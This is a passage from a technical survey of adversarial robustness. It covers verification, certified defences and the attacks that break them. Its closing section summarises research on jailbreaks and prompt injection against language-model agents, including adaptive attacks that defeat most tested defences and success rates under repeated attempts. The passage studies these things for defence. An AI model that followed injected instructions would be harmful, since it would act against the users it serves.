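With the more efficient integer program, Tjeng and colleagues could test whole MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. On the network with 4,804 ReLUs, at a bound of 0.1, the verifier found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images, including the 1.89% that the network misclassified without any change, and proved that the rest had none. True robust accuracy at this bound is therefore 95.62%, and an attacker with unlimited compute could not lower it. The calculation took about ten hours on eight processor cores.

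PGD had found errors on 4.11% of the 10,000 test images, so it missed 27 of the 438 vulnerable ones. The table gives the same comparison for all the networks in the study. Each figure is a percentage of test images, and the bounds for MNIST are on a scale from 0 to 1. "Unresolved" means the verifier reached its 20-minute limit for an image.

| Network and training | Bound | Wrong without attack | Wrong under PGD | Wrong under exact search | Unresolved |
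|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional, for proofs | 0.1 | 1.19 | 2.62 | 2.73 | 0.01 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, for proofs | 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 0 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 0.96 | 4.10 | 4.21 | 3.00 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02 | 9.03 | 9.74 | 0 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, for proofs | 0.1 | 4.18 | 11.51 | 14.36 | 16.45 |
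| MNIST, small convolutional, for proofs | 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 0 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, for proofs | 0.3 | 11.16 | 19.70 | 24.12 | 0.07 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, for proofs | 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 0 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, for proofs | 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, for proofs | 2/255 | 39.14 | 48.23 | 49.84 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, for proofs | 8/255 | 72.93 | 76.52 | 77.29 | 0.31 |

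"For proofs" means that the network was also trained to be easy to verify, which the next section explains. On every network, the verifier found an adversarial example for every image that PGD broke and for some that PGD didn't.

PGD came within 1 point of exact search on four of the five MNIST networks at a bound of 0.1. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, the gaps were 1.6 and 0.8 points, and would rise to 2.0 and 1.1 if every unresolved image were vulnerable. The CIFAR-10 network tested at 8/255 had only 27% accuracy before any attack.

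PGD did worse as the bound grew. For the small convolutional network trained for proofs, the gap rose from 0.3 points at a bound of 0.1 to 1.1, 3.1 and then 9.8 points at 0.4. At 0.4, PGD found no adversarial example for 43% of the correctly classified images that had one. That bound is an extreme test, though, because it lets an attacker turn most of an image nearly uniform grey.

For most of the missed images, the nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the allowed box. When a much smaller change is enough to fool the network, more of the box contains adversarial examples, and a random starting point is more likely to lead to one. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network could look robust to PGD if its training pushed many adversarial examples to just inside the edge of the box.

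Their analysis of the misses used only one random start per image, so a stronger attack would probably have found some of the missed examples. Mosbach and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network at a bound of 0.3, and 10,000 restarts lowered its accuracy by 4.7 points, similar to the gaps here at that bound.

### Branch and bound on larger networks

The strongest current verifiers still split on unstable units, but they have mostly replaced the linear programs with a faster calculation. The best known is α,β-CROWN. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues report in *Clip-and-Verify* that it was among the winning entries in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition from 2021 to 2025.

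It puts a straight line above and below each unstable ReLU and carries these lines through the network. This produces a linear lower limit on the correct class's lead, whose minimum over the box is as easy to calculate as in the three-weight classifier. In the tiny network above, the upper line for the first unit is $(t+1)/2$. The lower line for the second can be $\alpha(t - 0.5)$ with any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, so the lead is at least

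$$0.6 - \frac{t+1}{2} + 2\alpha(t - 0.5).$$

The lowest value of this expression is −2.4 when $\alpha = 1$ and −0.4 when $\alpha = 0$. The best choice, $\alpha = 0.25$, gives −0.15, the same answer as the linear program. The verifier finds good slopes by gradient ascent, which graphics processors can run on many cases at once. When it splits on a unit, it adds the new condition, such as $t \ge 0$, to the same calculation using another set of adjustable numbers, called β.

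*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven verifiers on equally expensive hardware, which gives an idea of how far exact search scales. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on four sets of problems. Each case is one network with one set of allowed inputs and a property to prove.

| Task | Parameters | Time limit per case | Unresolved |
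|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 0 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 0 of 1,080 |
| MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 575,000 or 1.1 million | At most 120 seconds on average | 27 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 71 of 200 |

The aircraft networks come from the Reluplex paper. Verifying their properties originally took from seconds to days, and some cases never finished. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 186 cases within the limit of about two minutes per case.

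On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 100 cases safe, found adversarial examples for 29, and left 35.5% unresolved. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this set of problems and had removed the images that a simpler version of its method could already verify, so the unresolved share would be lower on ordinary test images. The time limits are also short, so longer runs would settle more cases.

Verifiers can have bugs. Another verifier, NNV, reported 190 of the same 200 CIFAR-100 cases as safe. If the 29 adversarial examples are genuine, at least 19 of those reports are wrong. NNV includes a method for larger networks with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the discrepancy. Kaulen and colleagues also found that rounding can make an adversarial example work on one computer and fail on another, so they scored the competition with and without a small tolerance for such errors.

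### Why the gaps may be larger on other networks

Like the certified networks on RobustBench, most networks with exact answers are unusually easy to verify and may also be unusually easy to attack. The two small convolutional MNIST networks at a bound of 0.1 have the same architecture. The one trained for provable robustness had 121 unstable units per image, and the verifier settled every image in an average of 3.5 seconds. The adversarially trained one had 546, and the verifier took 136 seconds per image and left 3% of the images unresolved. PGD's known gap on that network is 0.1 points, but the unresolved images mean the true gap could be as large as 3.1 points.

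Unresolved images don't necessarily have adversarial examples, though. In the MNIST table, the network with one hidden layer left the most images unresolved, at 16.45%. Tjeng and colleagues set most of its smallest weights to zero, which raised its ordinary error rate by only 0.04 percentage points. The unresolved share fell to 3.23%, while the share of images with a known adversarial example rose only from 14.36% to 15.03%. The simplified network isn't quite the same classifier, but the result suggests that many of the original unresolved images were robust but hard to verify.

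Networks can also be built so that PGD misses almost every adversarial example. The competition includes SoundnessBench, a set designed to catch verifiers that wrongly report a network as safe. Every case in it has an adversarial example that the designers made hard for PGD to find. Defences with obfuscated gradients can have a similar effect on PGD, so small gaps on ordinary trained networks are weak evidence that the gap will be small for an unusual defence.

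Network size is another obstacle. The competition's CIFAR-100 networks have at most 3.8 million parameters, while Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network has about 366 million. Vision transformers are even harder. The competition's versions have only two or three layers, and the perturbation bound is 1/255, an eighth of the usual one.

Nobody can yet run an exact search on the networks that lead RobustBench, so AutoAttack might miss more adversarial examples on them than PGD missed on small networks. But to show that the 2024 leader has no real robustness, exact search would have to find adversarial examples for nearly all of the 73.7% of test images that survive AutoAttack. The largest confirmed gap between an attack and exact search in Tjeng and colleagues' study was 9.8 points, for an attack weaker than AutoAttack and at an extreme perturbation bound.

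## Defences with a mathematical guarantee, and attempts to break them

Exact search can't yet handle large networks, because too many of their units can change state. A defender can instead design or train a classifier so that a much simpler calculation is enough for a proof. When the calculation succeeds on an image, it yields a certificate, a guarantee that no change within a stated bound alters the label, however much compute the attacker has. These defences are therefore the clearest counterexamples to the claim that white-box attacks defeat every defence.

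### Carrying intervals through the network

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, starts with the allowed range of each colour value in an image and works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could have. If the correct class leads every other class even in the worst case, the image gets a certificate. This takes only about twice as much computation as an ordinary prediction.

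The ranges are usually too wide. In the tiny network from the discussion of exact search, the correct class leads by $0.6 - h_1 + 2h_2$, where $h_1$ ranges from 0 to 1 and $h_2$ from 0 to 0.5. IBP combines the worst value of each, $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$, and gets a lowest lead of −0.4. But whenever $h_1$ is 1, $h_2$ is 0.5, so the two worst values never occur together. The true lowest lead is 0.1, so the network is robust, but IBP can't prove it.

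IBP becomes useful when the defender also trains with it. The defender adds the interval bounds to the loss, which pushes the weights towards values that keep the ranges narrow. If training halved the weight on $h_1$, the interval calculation would give 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is enough for a certificate. But small weights also limit what the network can learn.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists CIFAR-10 results for interval bound propagation (IBP) and some of its successors. Of these, SABR trains on smaller ranges inside the box of allowed perturbations, while TAPS and STAPS combine interval bounds with projected gradient descent (PGD).

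| Training method | Bound ($\ell_\infty$) | Clean accuracy | Measured robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAPS | 2/255 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.5% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |
| TAPS | 8/255 | 49.1% | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |

At the usual bound of 8/255, no attack can push the SABR network's accuracy on these test images below 35.3%. Existing attacks lower it to 35.7%, so better ones could lower it by at most another 0.4 points. At a bound of 2/255, they could lower it by at most about another 3 points.

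Training a network so that its robustness can be proved greatly reduces its accuracy. The leading network on RobustBench has no certificate, but it has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under attack at 8/255. It is probably also more robust than the SABR network. It would be less robust only if the known attacks had missed adversarial examples for more than half of the images it still classified correctly under attack.

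Networks trained this way also remain small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses a seven-layer convolutional network, and its perturbation bound for Tiny ImageNet is only 1/255.

### Networks with limited sensitivity

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If a network has the constant $K$, changing the image by a Euclidean length of $r$ moves its list of class scores by at most $Kr$. Suppose the correct class leads by $m$. The shortest way to close the gap is for its score to fall by $m/2$ while a rival's rises by $m/2$, and together these make a move of length $m/\sqrt{2}$. So no change shorter than

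$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

can alter the label. With a lead of 0.8 and a constant of 1, the certified radius is 0.57. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives a version of this rule for $\ell_p$ norms in general. The constant is the same for every image, so the defender needs only one forward pass for both the prediction and the certificate, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out.

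It is hard to find a constant that is both valid and small. The constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that could each double a distance give $K = 1{,}024$, even if the whole network never stretches a distance by nearly that much for any image. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) calculates a tighter constant for the region around each image. On MNIST, this made the average certified radius 6.14 times as large as with a trivial bound.

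Other researchers design the network so that the simple product is already accurate. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so a layer that multiplies by such a matrix has a constant of 1, and so does any stack of these layers. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used this principle in *LipNeXt* to build networks of up to two billion parameters. Training multiplies each matrix by a small rotation at every step, which keeps it orthogonal apart from small errors that the program corrects periodically. The network takes the absolute value of some entries instead of using ReLUs.

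The network also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Image networks normally do this with convolutions, which replace each pixel with a weighted sum of those around it. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel (with the image wrapping round at its edges) preserves all distances only if it shifts the whole image, possibly also reversing the sign of every pixel value. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

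Widening the networks improved their certificates, but deepening them beyond 64 layers did not. In a test on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, quadrupling the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 layers to 128 changed it from 26.9% to 26.8%.

### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing can turn any classifier into one with certificates, whatever its size or design. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

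$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $f$ is the original classifier, $\eta$ the noise and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With $\sigma = 0.5$ on a CIFAR-10 image, it has a typical length of about 28.

Earlier work had proved that smoothing gives some protection. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that anyone can guarantee from the class probabilities alone. With two classes, the argument goes as follows:

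1. Suppose $f$ labels noisy copies of $x$ "frog" with probability $p$. An attacker who moves the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$ as well.
2. Nothing is known about $f$ except $p$, so assume the worst. The worst classifier gives the label "frog" to points that are common in the original cloud but rare in the shifted one. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result on statistical tests, it has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$.
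3. Only the distance along $\delta$ now matters. The boundary lies $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attacker's move brings the centre $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ standard deviations closer to it.
4. The probability of "frog" is therefore still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

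This is more than one half, so "frog" still wins, for every change shorter than $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. A change of length 1.0 leaves "frog" with at least 63% of the votes, but a change of length 1.2 might leave it with 47%. When there are more than two classes and the runner-up has a probability of at most $p_B$, the radius is

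$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The proof assumes nothing about the network's gradients, so obfuscating them could not inflate the result.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to put a lower limit on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. If the network assigns 99,000 of the 100,000 copies to that class, the lower limit is about 0.989, and the radius shrinks only from 1.16 to 1.14. With 99 copies out of 100, the radius would be 0.67. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 to that class, the radius can't exceed about 3.8 times the noise level.

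Computing a certificate took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on a graphics processor of the time. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer runs of the network. With 100 runs per image, ImageNet predictions took 0.15 seconds each, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 runs, it abstained on 1%.

An attacker can exploit these abstentions. A change within the certified radius can't make a wrong class win, but it can bring the vote close enough that the classifier often refuses to answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a winning margin as well. In the example above, guaranteeing "frog" at least 60% of the vote would reduce the radius from 1.16 to 1.04.

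Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% error rate is too high for security, and that lowering it takes many more runs. For most images, though, lowering it without more runs seems to shorten the radius only slightly. With 99,000 votes out of 100,000, cutting the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million shortens the radius by about 0.01. The number of runs is the more serious problem, since a Lipschitz network needs only one.

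### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives results for changes measured by Euclidean distance, with colour values from 0 to 1. HyCAS is a method based on smoothing, from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026).

| Method | Dataset | Bound ($\ell_2$) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
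| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| HyCAS (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 85.4% | 44.3% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Original smoothing (2019) | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| HyCAS (2026) | ImageNet | 1.5 | 72.3% | 32.7% |

The LipNeXt results on CIFAR-10 used extra synthetic training images. The clean figures for HyCAS may come from a lower noise level than the certified ones.

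At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, the 2019 smoothing method still beats the best Lipschitz network from 2026 by about 15 points, though it takes 100,000 times as many network runs per certificate. Cohen and colleagues tested it on only 500 images, but sampling error can't explain a gap that large. Later methods improve smoothing by putting a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise. According to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), these methods still lead on ImageNet but run 9 to 12 times slower than the paper's own method.

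The HyCAS paper reports 8.52% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2.0 with noise of 0.25. This looks odd because, at that noise level, the standard formula with 100,000 runs can't certify a radius above about 0.95. Either the method uses a different kind of certificate or the figure is wrong.

A Euclidean certificate gives limited protection against $\ell_\infty$ changes. BRONet, a Lipschitz network, has 42.5% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.42, but attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255 reduce its accuracy to 21.0%. The results are consistent because an $\ell_\infty$ change of that size can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, about four times the certified radius.

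### Wrong labels with valid certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, attacked certified classifiers with changes that are large but hard to notice. Their Shadow Attack replaces the perturbation bound with penalties:

$$\max_\delta\; L(f(x+\delta), y) - a\,P_1(\delta) - b\,P_2(\delta) - c\,P_3(\delta).$$

$P_1$ grows when the overall colour of the image shifts, $P_2$ when neighbouring pixels change by different amounts, and $P_3$ when red, green and blue change by different amounts. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the strength of each penalty. The resulting change tends to look like soft light and shade. To attack a smoothed classifier, the attacker averages the loss over 400 noisy copies of the image, so that most of them get the same wrong label and the classifier issues a certificate for it.

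The attack succeeded on every tested image for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. With noise of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the attacked images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. On ImageNet at the same noise level, the attacked images had a smaller average radius than natural images, 0.38 compared with 0.61. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked eight large networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a form of bound propagation, at 8/255. About 33% of the attacked images received a certified wrong label, while about 29% of natural images received a certified correct label.

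These certificates are all technically correct, as Ghiasi and colleagues themselves say. Each one covers the neighbourhood of the image the classifier received, which is the attacker's image. Two certified images with different labels can't have overlapping certified regions, so if their radii are 0.47 and 0.65, they must be at least 1.12 apart. The attacker has therefore left the region certified around the original.

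Their attack undermines the choice of threat model, not the theorem or the program, because people may overlook changes well outside a small Euclidean or $\ell_\infty$ bound. It also shows that a certificate for an incoming image doesn't indicate that the predicted label is right. A defender who cares about smooth changes needs a proof that covers them. Certified accuracy is unaffected, because evaluators calculate it on unaltered test images whose correct labels they know.

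*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) adds that certificates can help an attacker. An attacker who knows the certified radius can skip changes to the input that are too small to work. An attack that used this information found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. The changes still have to be larger than the certified radius.

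### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can invalidate a certificate. The three-weight classifier from the introduction has a score of 0.3 and weights with a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{0.38}$, so the exact distance to the boundary is $0.3/\sqrt{0.38} \approx 0.48666$. A computer that kept only three digits would report a radius of 0.487. A change of length 0.4868 in the worst direction lies within that radius but makes the score slightly negative, which changes the label.

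Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point rounding errors to attack the integer-program verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They darkened a test image until the verifier only just declared it robust. They then took the allowed image on which the correct class had the smallest lead, and made random changes of about 0.0000002 to its pixels until rounding errors made the network choose a wrong label. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the network's arithmetic, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. On the fastest implementation, which also rounds most coarsely, the attack succeeded for 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images.

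Cruder verifiers have some slack in their bounds, which protects them against rounding errors. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images safe but none of the darkened versions. Jia and Rinard could fool it only by building a special network in which rounding switches on a unit that should always be off. Such a network is a risk when a company verifies a network from someone it doesn't trust.

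The attack in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) moves straight towards the decision boundary by almost exactly the reported radius, then tries many neighbouring values that differ only in the last digits. It needs neither darkened images nor special networks. PGD misses such examples because its steps are far too large. The attack succeeded in over half of its attempts against random linear classifiers and in up to 15% against an MNIST neural network. Those rates count a change as allowed if its length, calculated with ordinary rounding, is within the radius. When the true length also had to be within the radius, the attack still succeeded, but less often.

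Smoothing has a similar weakness. Noise on a computer comes in discrete values, so the last digits of a noisy pixel can contain information about the original, and a classifier could respond to it. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, constructed a case in which smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 even though an adversarial example exists at a distance of 0.8. They also used the flaw to produce false certificates for CIFAR-10.

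All three papers refute programs that claimed to implement a theorem. The theorems themselves still hold for exact arithmetic.

Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error grows with the number of features and operations. In some cases their attack still worked after they had subtracted 0.1. They propose interval arithmetic, which always rounds in the safe direction. In the three-digit example, it would round the length of the weights up to 0.617 and the result down to 0.486, which is below the true distance.

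For neural networks, the analysis must also match the arithmetic of the deployed system. Jia and Rinard warn that a faster algorithm or a low-precision number format can invalidate a proof made for another implementation. An alternative is to restrict weights and activations to coarse steps, so that rounding removes all numerical error.

Voráček and Hein provide a version of smoothing that is correct on real computers, assuming only a source of fair coin flips. On images with a fixed set of colour values, it runs at essentially the same speed as the original. Its certificates were very similar to the old ones on the image classifiers they tested, which suggests that rounding had made the published guarantees unsound without inflating the certified accuracies much.

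### Whether such small changes matter

A more fundamental objection is that real attackers have no reason to stay within such small bounds. An attacker can put a visible sticker on a sign or submit an unusual image. The certified changes can be tiny. On an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, covers a change of one step each, on the scale from 0 to 255, to 1,296 of the 150,528 colour values, with the rest unchanged.

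Higher resolution doesn't remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images stay recognisable under more noise, which permits larger certified radii. But if the width and height both grow fourfold, the same change to every pixel also has four times the Euclidean length, so the larger radius covers only the same change per pixel as before.

The objection does little to weaken certificates as counterexamples to the claim, which concerns attacks within a defence's own threat model. Ordinary networks do fail under very small changes, as Huang and colleagues found at a Euclidean bound of 0.25. The SABR network's certificates also cover $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255, the same bound researchers use to test defences without proofs.

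The objection is stronger for practical security, although some attackers do need changes that nobody notices. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. If someone asks such a model to check a news photograph, a barely altered image can make it describe something else entirely, and the person has no sign that anything is wrong. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or overlook prohibited content, images made by running ordinary PGD on public models fooled six commercial systems 22% to 100% of the time.

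A guarantee against small changes would be useful there, but current ones are too weak to protect much. Even a guarantee with a Euclidean radius of 1.5 only covers changing every colour value of a 224 × 224 image by just under one step out of 255, and HyCAS certifies only about a third of ImageNet images at that radius.

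## Attacks on language models, and attacks designed by AI agents

The certificates and stable rankings that count against the claim are for classifiers, mostly image classifiers. Language models have nothing comparable, and attackers have done much better against them. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model not to give. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for a user, to make the model do something the user never asked for.

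### Why text is a harder test

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. PGD can change a colour value by a tiny amount, and the loss then changes roughly as the gradient predicts. A token can only be swapped for another, which can have unpredictable effects. This is a bigger obstacle than the number of candidates. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow $10^{100}$ texts, far fewer than the $10^{3780}$ images in the box around a CIFAR-10 picture, which PGD searches easily on an undefended network. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a standard gradient attack uses 256,000 queries to optimise 20 tokens (500 steps of 512 queries each). They still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable, and expert humans routinely do better by trial and error.

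Defenders of language models have no agreed perturbation bound. Adversarial training needs a set of allowed changes to search, but Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that nobody can know this set in advance for text. A rewritten request may share hardly any words with the original and still mean the same thing. This also makes it unclear what a certificate should cover, since a proof of robustness to any 20 added tokens would not cover a request rewritten from scratch.

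Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that no defence inside the model can offer any guarantee against prompt injection. They reason that current models don't reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the text they should only read.

Success is also harder to measure for attacks on language models. Anyone can check whether an altered image has been mislabelled, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, and researchers often use another language model to decide. Nasr and colleagues found that automated attacks sometimes scored higher without achieving the real goal, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

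### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, much as earlier researchers had tested image defences. Three add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, and four use a separate filter to detect attacks. The other two try to detect injections using information the attacker isn't supposed to have. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing the defence on a fixed list of known attacks or a weak general-purpose one. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

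Nasr and colleagues attacked the twelve defences with small budgets. An automated search could query the system up to 800 times per case, and a reinforcement learning method ran 32 sessions of five attempts each. They also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They used gradients against only one defence, so most of the breaks needed less access than a white-box attacker has.

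The automated search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, from the reported 2% to 96%. Two defences against jailbreaks, Circuit Breakers and RPO, failed in 100% and 98% of cases. The table gives attack success rates for seven other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools to do office tasks. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark.

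| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
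| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence tested on it that way would look perfect. The search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one. With only about 80 cases per test, some of the differences between defences may be noise.

These are partial breaks on GPT-5 Mini, since the attacks still failed in 19% to 53% of cases. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the success rate. They also report that most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so the extra budget would probably have to go toward separate searches, much like restarts in PGD.

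On 29 competition scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every one. The best participant to try all 29 succeeded in only 75%. Much of the human advantage therefore came from having many people try different things.

Most of the defences didn't greatly increase the number of queries an attack needed either. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard, the highest figure for that model. Knowing how the defence worked helped somewhat. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON in 76% of cases with no information about it and in 95% with full knowledge of its design.

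### What repeated attempts add

Most submissions in the competition failed. In one challenge, only 0.2% of submissions fooled GPT-5 Mini, with or without Prompt Sandwiching. But if each submission had an independent 0.2% chance of success, an attacker who made 500 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. As with random image defences, a low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

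Real attempts aren't independent, though. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for prompt injections against its model Claude Opus 4.5 in programming tasks. The attack succeeded in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt in every case had a 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Some cases must therefore be much harder than others, as some images are for PGD with restarts. These figures don't show whether the success rate eventually levels off below 100%.

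### Limiting what the model can do

Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix their plan of action before reading untrusted material. They expected the attack to fail by design in most of their scenarios, because hidden instructions can't change a plan that is already fixed. Such systems come closest to the certified defences for images, but their protection comes from restricting what they can do. They suit only some tasks, because an assistant often has to read an email before it can plan what to do.

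Narisetty and colleagues report that one such system, CaMeL, completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system. No injection succeeded within its threat model, but its inventors showed that information could still leak through side channels.

Another system, Progent, checks each action against a set of rules. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small open model, averaging three runs. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but this doesn't justify putting the risk below 4.2%, because an attacker can still use the more successful attacks. The adaptive attack was a single handmade template that used no gradients, so its low success rate is weak evidence that Progent would withstand an attacker who kept improving the attack.

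### More compute for training and for attacks

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied the compute of both the attacker and the defender. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, so each input had a clear correct answer. In the main experiments, a white-box attacker could add ten tokens to the end of the text.

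Size alone did not reliably protect a model. When classifying film reviews, the smallest model in one family failed under nearly every attack, while the largest failed under less than 20% of them. In spam detection, one model was easier to attack than another despite having over 50 times as many parameters.

Adversarial training worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved. But attack success still rose smoothly as the attacker used more compute, with no sign of the plateau seen in adversarially trained image networks. The attacks in the main scaling test ran for at most 128 steps, so a plateau might appear with more steps.

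Howe and colleagues then measured how much attack compute, $A$, was needed for a 2% success rate after a given amount of compute for adversarial training, $D$. For a model of fixed size, the results roughly follow

$$A \propto D^{s}, \qquad s < 1.$$

If $s$ were 0.5, the attacker would need only ten times as much compute to keep up with a hundredfold increase in training compute. An attacker who matched each doubling by the defender would therefore be adding more compute than necessary to keep up. The exponent doesn't account for the defender's advantage of training only once, while the attacker needs more compute for each input.

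Larger models needed more compute to attack after the same amount of adversarial training. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. That projection is based on models with at most about 12 billion parameters and on attacks much like those used in training. When the attacker put the adversarial tokens at the start of the text instead of the end, no model reliably kept its robustness. A defender who doesn't know which changes in the attack to expect may therefore get much less from extra training than the trend suggests.

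### More compute for reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues used the defender's compute differently, letting two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before answering, without any adversarial training. They also varied the attacker's resources, such as prompt length or the number of queries or optimisation steps.

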